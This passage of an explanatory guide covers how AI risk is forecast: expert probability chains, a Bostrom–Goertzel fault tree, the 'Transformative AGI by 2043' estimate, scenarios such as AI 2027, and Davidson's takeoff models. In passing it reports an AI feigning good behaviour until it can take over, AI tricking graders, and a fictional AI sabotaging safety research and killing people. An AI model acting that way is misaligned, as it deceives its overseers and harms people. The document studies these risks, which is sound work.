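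Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones, but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities and gave narrower ranges. Without data on real attacks, this comparison can't show whether the humans or the models were more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they hope that publishing them will let other experts say exactly which ones they dispute.

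### Software for the arithmetic

Several general-purpose programs can run these calculations. Analytica, which MTAIR used to draw its map, also automatically calculates how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. Guesstimate is an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as single numbers. Squiggle is a small programming language in which a modeller writes the distributions and formulas for this kind of estimate.

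If two inputs should rise and fall together, the modeller has to build in that connection, because none of these programs can infer it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, for example, acknowledges that its inputs are probably related but treats them as independent.

### Comparing two experts

Once two experts have put numbers into the same model, we can work out which inputs account for the difference between their answers. Suppose an explosion requires the three conditions on MTAIR's software path, and the experts' estimates (invented here) are as follows.

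| Condition | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty:** improvements do not become exponentially harder | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Bottlenecks:** progress depends mainly on intelligence, not on something slower | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Ceiling:** there is no limit just above the human level | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Explosion:** all of the above | 0.504 | 0.096 |

A's and B's final answers differ by 0.408. One way to explain the gap is to replace one of A's inputs with B's, see how far A's answer falls, then restore the original input and repeat with the next. You can also start from B and substitute A's inputs.

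| Input swapped | Fall from A's 0.504 | Rise from B's 0.096 | Share of the gap on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.252 | 0.096 | 42% |
| Bottlenecks | 0.288 | 0.128 | 51% |
| Ceiling | 0.056 | 0.012 | 7% |
| Total | 0.596 | 0.236 | 100% |

The separate effects add up to far more than the gap if you start from A and far less if you start from B, because the estimates are multiplied together and the effect of changing one depends on the size of the others. Lowering the difficulty estimate from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces A's final probability a lot because A's other estimates are high. The same change has less effect for someone who already thinks bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion.

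Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A's answer is 5.25 times B's, and that ratio is the product of the ratios for the three inputs: 2 for difficulty, about 2.33 for bottlenecks and 1.125 for the ceiling. The logarithms of these ratios add up to the logarithm of 5.25, and each input's share in the last column is its logarithm divided by that total. Another method is to change A's inputs to B's one at a time, keeping each change in place, and average each input's effect over all six possible orders. This gives nearly the same shares (42%, 50% and 8%).

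So A and B could mostly ignore the ceiling and discuss difficulty and bottlenecks. But even if B fully adopted A's view of bottlenecks, B's answer would rise only to 0.224, less than half of A's. The log shares give a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 the same weight as one from 0.8 to 0.4, and they are undefined if either expert enters zero.

All of this assumes the conditions are independent. Perhaps A thinks that if AI remains easy to improve, researchers will also find ways around slow experiments. A might then give the bottleneck condition a 0.85 chance if the difficulty condition holds and only a 0.1 chance if it does not. The overall chance of the bottleneck condition is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7, but the chance of an explosion is now 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.612.

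The answer has risen by 0.108, nearly twice the effect of swapping A's ceiling estimate for B's, even though A's three original estimates haven't changed. An interviewer must therefore specify whether they are asking "How likely is this?" or "How likely is this if the previous condition holds?" If A answered one question and B the other, they could appear to disagree about bottlenecks when they didn't.

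Combining both experts' estimates into a single forecast raises a similar problem. Averaging their estimates at each node gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.255. Averaging their final answers gives 0.300. The node-by-node method gives a lower result because it mixes in imaginary experts who agree with A about difficulty and B about bottlenecks, or the reverse, even though in A and B optimism about one condition goes with optimism about the others. In the cyber project, Murray and colleagues avoided this mixing by simulating each expert separately and pooling the results.

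An expert's doubts about their own estimates can also make the product look smaller than it is. Suppose an event has two conditions, and you think each one's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If your doubts about the two are independent, the product could be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. The median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, the same as if you had entered 0.5 twice. The mean is the relevant figure for the chance that the event will happen. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates the effect with Carlsmith's six conditions. Adding uncertainty to the inputs lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. In the two-condition example, if the probabilities were always both high or both low, the mean would rise from 0.25 to 0.41, because their covariance adds 0.16.

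### Bostrom and Goertzel in a fault tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) compares two real experts in this way, Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could easily end in catastrophe. Goertzel, who had also long written on the subject, had published detailed objections.

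Baum and colleagues' fault tree joins six events with AND gates, so all six must occur. A self-improving AI must be possible, someone must create one that takes off, and people must fail to contain it before it can dominate the world. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must fail to develop safe goals by itself, and other agents must fail to deter it from causing harm. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of possibility, creation and the lack of deterrence to 1 for both experts, and compared the experts on the other three events.

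On containment, Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that an AI of middling intelligence would find it too hard to keep its lies consistent, and that people would notice its bad values early. On human-made goals, Bostrom expects human values to be very hard to specify. Goertzel leans towards thinking they are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so. On the AI's own goals, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it already has, whereas Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which might or might not suit humans.

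| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each column gives a 0.51 chance of catastrophe for Bostrom and 0.1 for Goertzel. The last column shows the weight Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom on each event, with the remainder going to Goertzel. They found Goertzel more convincing about containment and human-made goals, and Bostrom much more convincing about whether an AI would keep its goals. Their weighted answer was about 0.25, and equal weights gave 0.26. The two results are similar because siding with Goertzel on two questions happened to offset siding with Bostrom on the third. The equal-weight answer is lower than 0.31, the average of the two men's final answers, because Baum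 and colleagues combined the views event by event.

On a log scale, about half of the gap comes from human-made goals, 39% from the AI's own goals and 11% from containment. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied the underlying probabilities. Baum and colleagues estimated them from the two men's writings and had low confidence in them, so the shares are an unreliable guide to what the two should discuss. Containment's share is small largely because Baum and colleagues decided that the dispute about deception should change the containment probability by only ten percentage points.

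The probabilities of 1 don't affect the ratio between the two answers, but they make both answers too high. Baum and colleagues thought the creation of a self-improving AI was far from guaranteed. If they had given it a probability of 0.2 for both men, the answers would have been about 0.10 and 0.02. Setting this probability to 1 also removes much of the takeoff debate from the comparison, since the two men then cannot differ over whether takeoff will happen. Takeoff speed affects the answers only through containment, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to stop the AI.

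The tree is more informative about policy. Bostrom has favoured isolating the scientists who build superintelligence, while Goertzel thinks an AI will turn out better if it interacts with many people. Baum and colleagues describe a trade-off: strict confinement makes containment more likely to succeed but may prevent the AI from learning human values. They don't estimate the size of this trade-off, but the inputs to their tree show why the two men might choose differently.

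Suppose confinement lowers the chance of containment failure by 0.1. With Bostrom's numbers, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals would have to rise from 0.9 to 1.08 to cancel the benefit, which is impossible. With Goertzel's numbers, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 would cancel it. Bostrom could therefore support confinement and Goertzel oppose it even if they fully agreed on its effects.

### When a chain has ten links

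A fault tree made only of AND gates is a chain of conditions, and adding conditions can only lower its probability. Ten conditions with a 95% chance each give a combined chance of about 60%. That figure is correct if the event requires all ten conditions and each estimate assumes the earlier ones have been met. Critics of long chains doubt that forecasters usually meet these requirements.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, estimates a chain of ten probabilities. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, so a superhuman but very expensive system would not count.

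| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI do not derail it | 90% |
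| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The running-cost estimate is the lowest and attracted strong criticism, partly because it rests on a high estimate of how much computation the brain does. But raising it from 16% to 50% would increase the final answer only to about 1.25%. To reach 10%, the ten estimates would need an average of about 79%, compared with 58% now. (These are geometric averages, which suit products.)

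One reader objected that several of the steps are closely connected. Cheap AI and a huge expansion in chip production, for instance, would probably arrive together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but answered that their estimates already assume success in the earlier steps. Their 46% forecast for chip production would have been far lower without that assumption.

In principle this is a complete answer, because multiplying the right conditional probabilities allows for any amount of dependence, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each roughly even odds and arrived at about 2%. But if Trump survived the first few stages, that would show Silver's view of the race was wrong, so the later stages should have looked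 much easier. Similarly, someone who thinks cheap AI is unlikely has to imagine that it exists and ask what else they must have been wrong about.

The estimate for war may contain this mistake. A critic pointed out that much of the risk came from the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan, which would probably matter less if production had expanded massively, as an earlier step requires. The reply was that the estimate might indeed rely too much on where factories are today. Correcting this estimate alone would have little effect, since raising the chance of avoiding a war from 70% to 90% moves the final answer from 0.4% to about 0.5%. Small corrections to every step would matter more. If each estimate were a tenth higher, with the one for depressions capped at 100%, the final answer would be about 2.5 times as large.

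A more serious objection is that the chain leaves out other routes. In a comment on the paper, one critic compared it to asking whether the sum of five independent random quantities will be above average, and answering as if all five had to be above average. The sum is above average half the time, but all five quantities are above average only 1 time in 32. AI progress may work like the sum, because unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders again replied that they were using conditional probabilities. That does not meet the objection, since even perfect conditional probabilities would give only the chance that all five quantities are above average. But the critic withdrew part of the complaint, because the paper's cost estimate allows for algorithms more efficient than the brain.

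Another critic noticed that the chain includes five chance events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up. A race between countries, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI or an investment boom might still bring transformative AGI by 2043 after some step had failed. Giving each a 5% chance of doing so raises the final probability from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. The critic admitted that speeding progress up enough might be harder than derailing it if transformative AGI was otherwise going to miss 2043 by decades. Still, the reply accepted that including such events was very reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

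Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see their estimates, which run from 16% to 95%, as evidence of their uncertainty about each step. But multiplying these ten uncertain estimates produces a very confident conclusion, which is what readers will use. In their defence, a ten-step chain need not produce a tiny probability. The same approach gives about a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, which requires the steps to average about 91%.

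This counters the objection that the method would make anything look impossible, but it is a weak test of the 2043 forecast. An alternative route with a 14% chance of success would raise the 2100 figure only from 41% to about 49%, but it would multiply the 2043 figure by more than thirty.

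## What do written scenarios add to a probability model?

A probability model can give the chance that AI takes off by a certain date without describing what people do before then. A written scenario follows one possible course of events, usually year by year, so its writers must decide what happens first and how companies and governments respond. Some teams derive several contrasting scenarios from a list of uncertain factors, while others write a single story in as much detail as they can.

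### Sorting through the combinations

The usual way to derive scenarios is morphological analysis. You list the uncertain factors, give each a few possible values, strike out inconsistent combinations, and write up a handful of the rest.

Suppose the factors are the pace of AI progress (plateau, steady or takeoff), the number of leading projects (one or many) and whether the best models are open (anyone can download them) or closed. These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If you think no project could stay far ahead during a plateau, you can remove two of them. If you think nobody would release the best models openly during a takeoff, you can remove two more. If you also think a lone leader would never release its models openly, you can remove one more, which leaves seven. You might then write scenarios for three of these, such as a plateau with many open projects, steady progress with many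 closed ones, and a takeoff led by a single closed project.

Larger problems have too many combinations to check one by one. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven factors with six values each, which produce 279,936 combinations. Analysts instead compare the values two at a time, which takes only 756 checks in this example. Rejecting a pair eliminates the 7,776 combinations that contain it. Ritchey reports that this process can remove 90% or even 99% of the total.

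Analysts can reject a pair because it is contradictory or very implausible in practice. They can also reject it because of their own values or priorities, though Ritchey wants them to label such cases clearly. The check doesn't record causal direction or probability, so a combination with a 50% chance and one with a 2% chance look the same once both have passed.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for the five scenarios that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present in *Advanced AI*. The team began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions:

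- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too capable for humans to check?
- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download very powerful models?
- Have the US and China both launched huge national projects to win the race?
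- Have at least 20 countries, including the US and China, made a binding agreement to restrict AI development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations describes four kinds of scenario it excluded. For example, it excluded a US–China arms race without automated AI research because the team doubted that governments would make AI a security priority without that automation. It also excluded scenarios with powerful open models that nobody misuses, which the team thought possible but less relevant to policymakers than misuse.

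The four exclusions leave 210 combinations. (The printed code for the rule on open models is the reverse of its explanation, but correcting it doesn't change the count.) The team reduced these to about ten storylines by grouping similar combinations and judging which differences mattered for policy. Most of the selection therefore depended on judgement, and a different team could have chosen a very different set. The centre gave no likelihoods, so treating each of the five scenarios as 20% likely would be a mistake.

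The team also dropped factors that it considered causes of the nine it kept. One was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The five scenarios therefore do not differ on Yudkowsky and Christiano's main disagreement, which is whether takeoff will be discontinuous.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) gives a clearer count for a similar exercise that the office ran in 2023. Five factors with two extremes each made 32 combinations, of which 13 passed the consistency checks. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

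### A plateau and a take-off

The centre's scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Plateau and Take-off both start in mid-2025 with AI that is good at coding and mathematics, but their assumptions about what happens next differ.

| | Plateau | Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good internet data runs out, and synthetic data is costly and ineffective | Each generation of AI produces useful training data for the next |
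| Grading AI's work | Every field needs its own checking software, which AI learns to trick | AI systems can grade one another, even on tasks such as writing |
| AI research | AI helps with coding but gets lost in long tasks | AI triples the pace of research during 2027 |
| Investment | Disappointing products and a weak economy drive investors away | Profits from early agents pay for larger data centres |
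| Governments | They treat AI as one priority among many | The US and China back their leading companies |

The difference in hardware is smaller than you might expect. In the centre's projections, the computation used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off, though the Take-off story itself gives a factor of more than five. It matters more whether AI can produce and grade its own training material outside fields like mathematics, where software can check the answer. If it can, better AI leads to better training, which improves AI further. Someone arguing for one scenario over the other could start with evidence on that question.

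AI advances much further in the slowest of the newer scenarios than in the slowest older ones. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and companies can't raise the money to train larger models. In the Government Office for Science's slowest scenarios, published in June 2026, progress continues until 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code.

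### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a single scenario instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people.

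In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027, when AI can do almost all of the company's coding, China steals its best model. AI then goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design, and it works.

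The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), Lifland says they added the second ending partly to work out what success would require and partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending in which alignment took more than a few months to solve, but could not find a realistic way for the US and China to wait that long. Their failure to find one is informative, although it may partly reflect the team's assumptions about the two governments.

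The story came with separate forecasts of computing power, security, timelines, takeoff speed and the AI's goals. The team did much of the work on computing power early and used the numbers directly in the story. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the main events to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says these two forecasts helped the team space out the milestones but mostly explained its reasoning. The story is therefore not simply a narrative version of a typical simulation run.

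### Why 2027 was not the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected AGI in 2027. In fact, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The median, or 50% date, was later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
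| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. AGI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive much sooner than the most likely date but could arrive decades later.

Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and would have been annoying to change. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies a roughly one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

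The confusion resurfaced in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared his old mode with his new median. His median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027, the old mode, makes the delay look a year longer. The year in the scenario's title made this mistake easy, and the group concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

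### For and against detailed stories

Supporters of detailed scenarios say this format forces critics to be specific. Alexander hoped that people who thought *AI 2027* was wrong would write their own version, and some did. Lunt quotes that hope in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and responds with public predictions. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects to an unstated assumption about how quickly the leading AI would gain overwhelming economic and destructive power. He sets aside the date and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. Comparing dates alone might never have revealed his objection.

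The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he calls the scenario masterful at making one nightmare vivid but complains that it gives no probabilities for alternatives. He compares it to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which extra detail made a description more believable but less probable. After reading about a politically active woman named Linda, most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

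Marcus is right about the psychology, and the team never gave a probability for the story as a whole. Adding a detail to a story, like adding a condition to a chain, can only make the whole less likely. Lifland accepts this and recalls that the team gave the AI's particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific guess about them was unlikely to be right.

Every real future will contain many details that would have looked unlikely beforehand, so an improbable plot can still make a sound general point. Readers can test how much a detail matters by changing it and seeing what else has to change. In the race ending, the AI kills people with a biological weapon. Lifland thinks the AI could have succeeded in other ways by then, so doubts about the weapon hardly affect the conclusion. The theft of OpenBrain's model matters more. Without it, the company would have a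 longer lead over China, and the committee might well vote to slow down. But a reader who rejects the theft can still accept the forecast that AI will rapidly improve itself.

If writers build a scenario one step at a time and always choose the likeliest next event, the result will be too uneventful. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, probably nothing extraordinary will happen, but over three years there is about a two-in-three chance that something will. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events.

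The same habit can make events in a story happen too fast. Suppose AI must pass four milestones, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and an independent 40% chance of taking two years. A writer who picks the likelier duration each time will have AI pass all four in two years. The chance of all four taking six months is only 13%, and the median total is five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues also had overall forecasts to check their dates against, but a writer without such forecasts could easily make this mistake.

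### What a date leaves out

Two forecasters could agree exactly on when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about what happens next. A written scenario specifies the order of events, which a distribution of arrival dates leaves out. In *AI 2027*, China steals the model before the warning signs appear, so OpenBrain has a lead of only a few months when the committee votes. If the warning signs had come first, the committee could have considered them with a much longer lead.

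The outcome also depends on more than how capable AI is. Two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios have equally capable AI in 2030. In one, defences mostly keep up with cyberattacks and job losses are limited. In the other, powerful open models are widely available, misuse is widespread and many more people lose their jobs.

A single forecast also doesn't show how people's choices affect the outcome, because it averages over them. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking how a forecast changes under different decisions, and using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policies out of its scenarios so that officials can add a policy to each one and consider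 whether it would still work.

A scenario can also suggest what to watch for. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink slow timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. In Plateau, the test is a model that a leading company trains in early 2027 with five times as much computation as any public model. In one ending the model is only slightly better and investors pull out, while in the other it is much more reliable and rivals rush to copy it.

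The signs may be harder to see in a fast takeoff. In the Take-off scenario, the leading company stops releasing its best model in 2027 to use the computing power for its own research. Later that year it announces that it has reached AGI and releases an open model, which amazes the public but is already five months out of date.

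## How do growth models turn assumptions into a takeoff speed?

A growth model calculates the pace of takeoff from assumptions about how research effort improves AI and how better AI adds to research effort, so it can include the feedback loop that MTAIR's map had to leave out. Davidson helped build two such models. The Full Takeoff Model of 2023 covers chips, software and the whole economy, while a smaller model from 2025 holds the supply of chips fixed and covers only software.

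### The Full Takeoff Model

The full model still divides distance by speed, but the speed changes as AI does more of the research. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy bases the distance on the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. The best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) with 2020 algorithms, over 300 billion times as much as one of the biggest training runs of the time. AI that can do 20% of the tasks needs 10³² FLOP, and the model interpolates between the two.

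The gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher, so a very speculative extrapolation is that a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. Making an AI model ten times as large might take 100 times as much training computation, or two orders of magnitude. But the brain comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. An AI that is excellent at some tasks and very bad at others could automate 20% of them long before the rest.

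The speed comes from three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson could estimate each rate separately. He assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks.

- **Software:** total research effort to date grows by 25% a year, and each doubling of it doubles software efficiency 1.25 times. Software efficiency therefore grows by about 31% a year.
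- **Hardware:** each doubling of all past research spending doubles computation per dollar about five times. But a total that has built up over decades responds slowly to a new burst of spending, so at first computation per dollar doubles only about every three years.
- **Spending:** the world's spending on AI computation doubles every three years or so. The share that goes to the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

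Together these raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap takes eight years.

In that calculation, companies build ever better AI but use it only for demonstrations. To add automation, Davidson borrowed a method from growth economics. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project, the human researchers can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up with them. The company can also run far more copies of the AI than it had researchers, but each additional copy helps less because the tasks that only humans can do limit the whole project's progress.

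| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if AI only keeps pace with the humans | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, the middle column is 1/(1 − *x*) and the last column is that value cubed. The cube comes from Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow down the rest. In the full model, some tasks also need equipment, and software research needs chips for experiments, so output stays limited even after AI can do all the thinking. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no new equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

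At each time step, the model calculates how many tasks AI can do, how much that speeds up research and economic growth, and how much effective compute the next training run will have. Davidson's takeoff estimate changed a lot as he added these parts.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with human investment only | 8 years |
| A fuller account of human investment and its delays | 12 years |
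| The same with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 years |

The simulation's median takeoff is shorter than the one the best guesses produce, partly because some inputs can't go together. If AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best model, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be a factor of 10,000. Dropping such combinations reduces the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff to about four years. The rest of the difference comes from the chance that AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy, in which case AI would already be doing much of that research when takeoff starts.

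Assuming no sudden jump in ability, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five. His overall forecast had the same three-year median as the simulation but a wider spread. He lowered the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 because the model leaves out most kinds of sudden jump. He raised the 90th from 12.5 years to 20 because the model also leaves out delays in training and deploying AI.

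These figures depend heavily on how much computation AGI requires. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ raised Davidson's overall chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to 40%. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. AGI would also arrive while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so a company could cross much of the gap by buying or renting more of them. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore also disagree about takeoff speed.

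### The web version, and GATE

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can test such disagreements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for Davidson's model. In the site's "playground", users can change the inputs, including the computation needed for AGI, the size of the gap, the growth of investment and the returns to research, and see new graphs and tables. The site also has a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples, a more aggressive version that assumes AGI needs less computation, and a rough ranking of which inputs matter most.

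Users can't change the assumption that AGI could have been trained with the ideas of 2020, given enough computation. Someone who thinks AGI needs a wholly new idea could only enter an enormous computation requirement. That would produce a slow, smooth takeoff, even though they might expect a late, sudden one.

Epoch AI's later model, GATE (2025), also converts effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can automate. Davidson set the growth of spending after the wake-up as an input, while GATE calculates it from the choices of simulated investors, who look ahead and decide how much to spend on chips and research. If they expect automation to pay well, they invest heavily before it arrives. GATE is therefore better suited to questions about output, wages and investment, but the accuracy of its results depends on how closely real investors resemble the well-informed ones in the model.

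### The software loop

Davidson thought in 2023 that going from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. You can study that period with a much simpler model, in which the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research.

Let *A* be software efficiency, defined so that doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

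growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L* × *A*^(−1/*r*)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The last factor shrinks as *A* grows, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Solving the equation gives *A* proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, so each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency *r* times. Economists call *r* the returns to research.

Since the researchers are themselves AI running on a fixed number of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives

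growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is less than 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes two months:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.7 days | 6.6 months |
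| 1 | The same | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 9.5 months | 49 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, so even the slowest row represents a great deal of progress in four years. In the top row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 6.8 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

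The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the work done. It assumes that experiments never run short of chips, that new models take no time to train, and that *r* stays the same as software improves. Most of the debate about a software intelligence explosion is about these assumptions.

### A version with limits

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relax several of these assumptions. Their model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect a smaller speed-up in software progress because the copies would duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. Their economic formula gives a speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of researchers pointed to 10 or more,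 depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

They also add a number, *p*, for how much extra parallel labour helps. At their median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 23%. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but the pace changes much more gradually on either side of it. With a first doubling of two months, ten doublings now take about 13 months at *r* = 2 and 26 months at *r* = 0.8. The slow path takes twice as long as the fast one, compared with seven times as long in the simple loop.

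Finally, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a ceiling, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Their median starting value for *r* is 1.2, so *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The explosion then slows, although progress may remain very fast for some time.

Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, largely by comparing AI with the brain. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in learning from birth to age 30. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, it would have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning. They then guess how much further learning could improve, for instance through better teaching material or better communication between copies.

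The largest of these guesses comes from a rule of thumb for training language models, which implies that the brain has far too little experience for its size. Correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation that published the model, James Tillman doubts the estimate because the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson has agreed that the range is too narrow. Widening it would make both very dramatic and very short explosions more likely.

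### Where the estimate of r comes from

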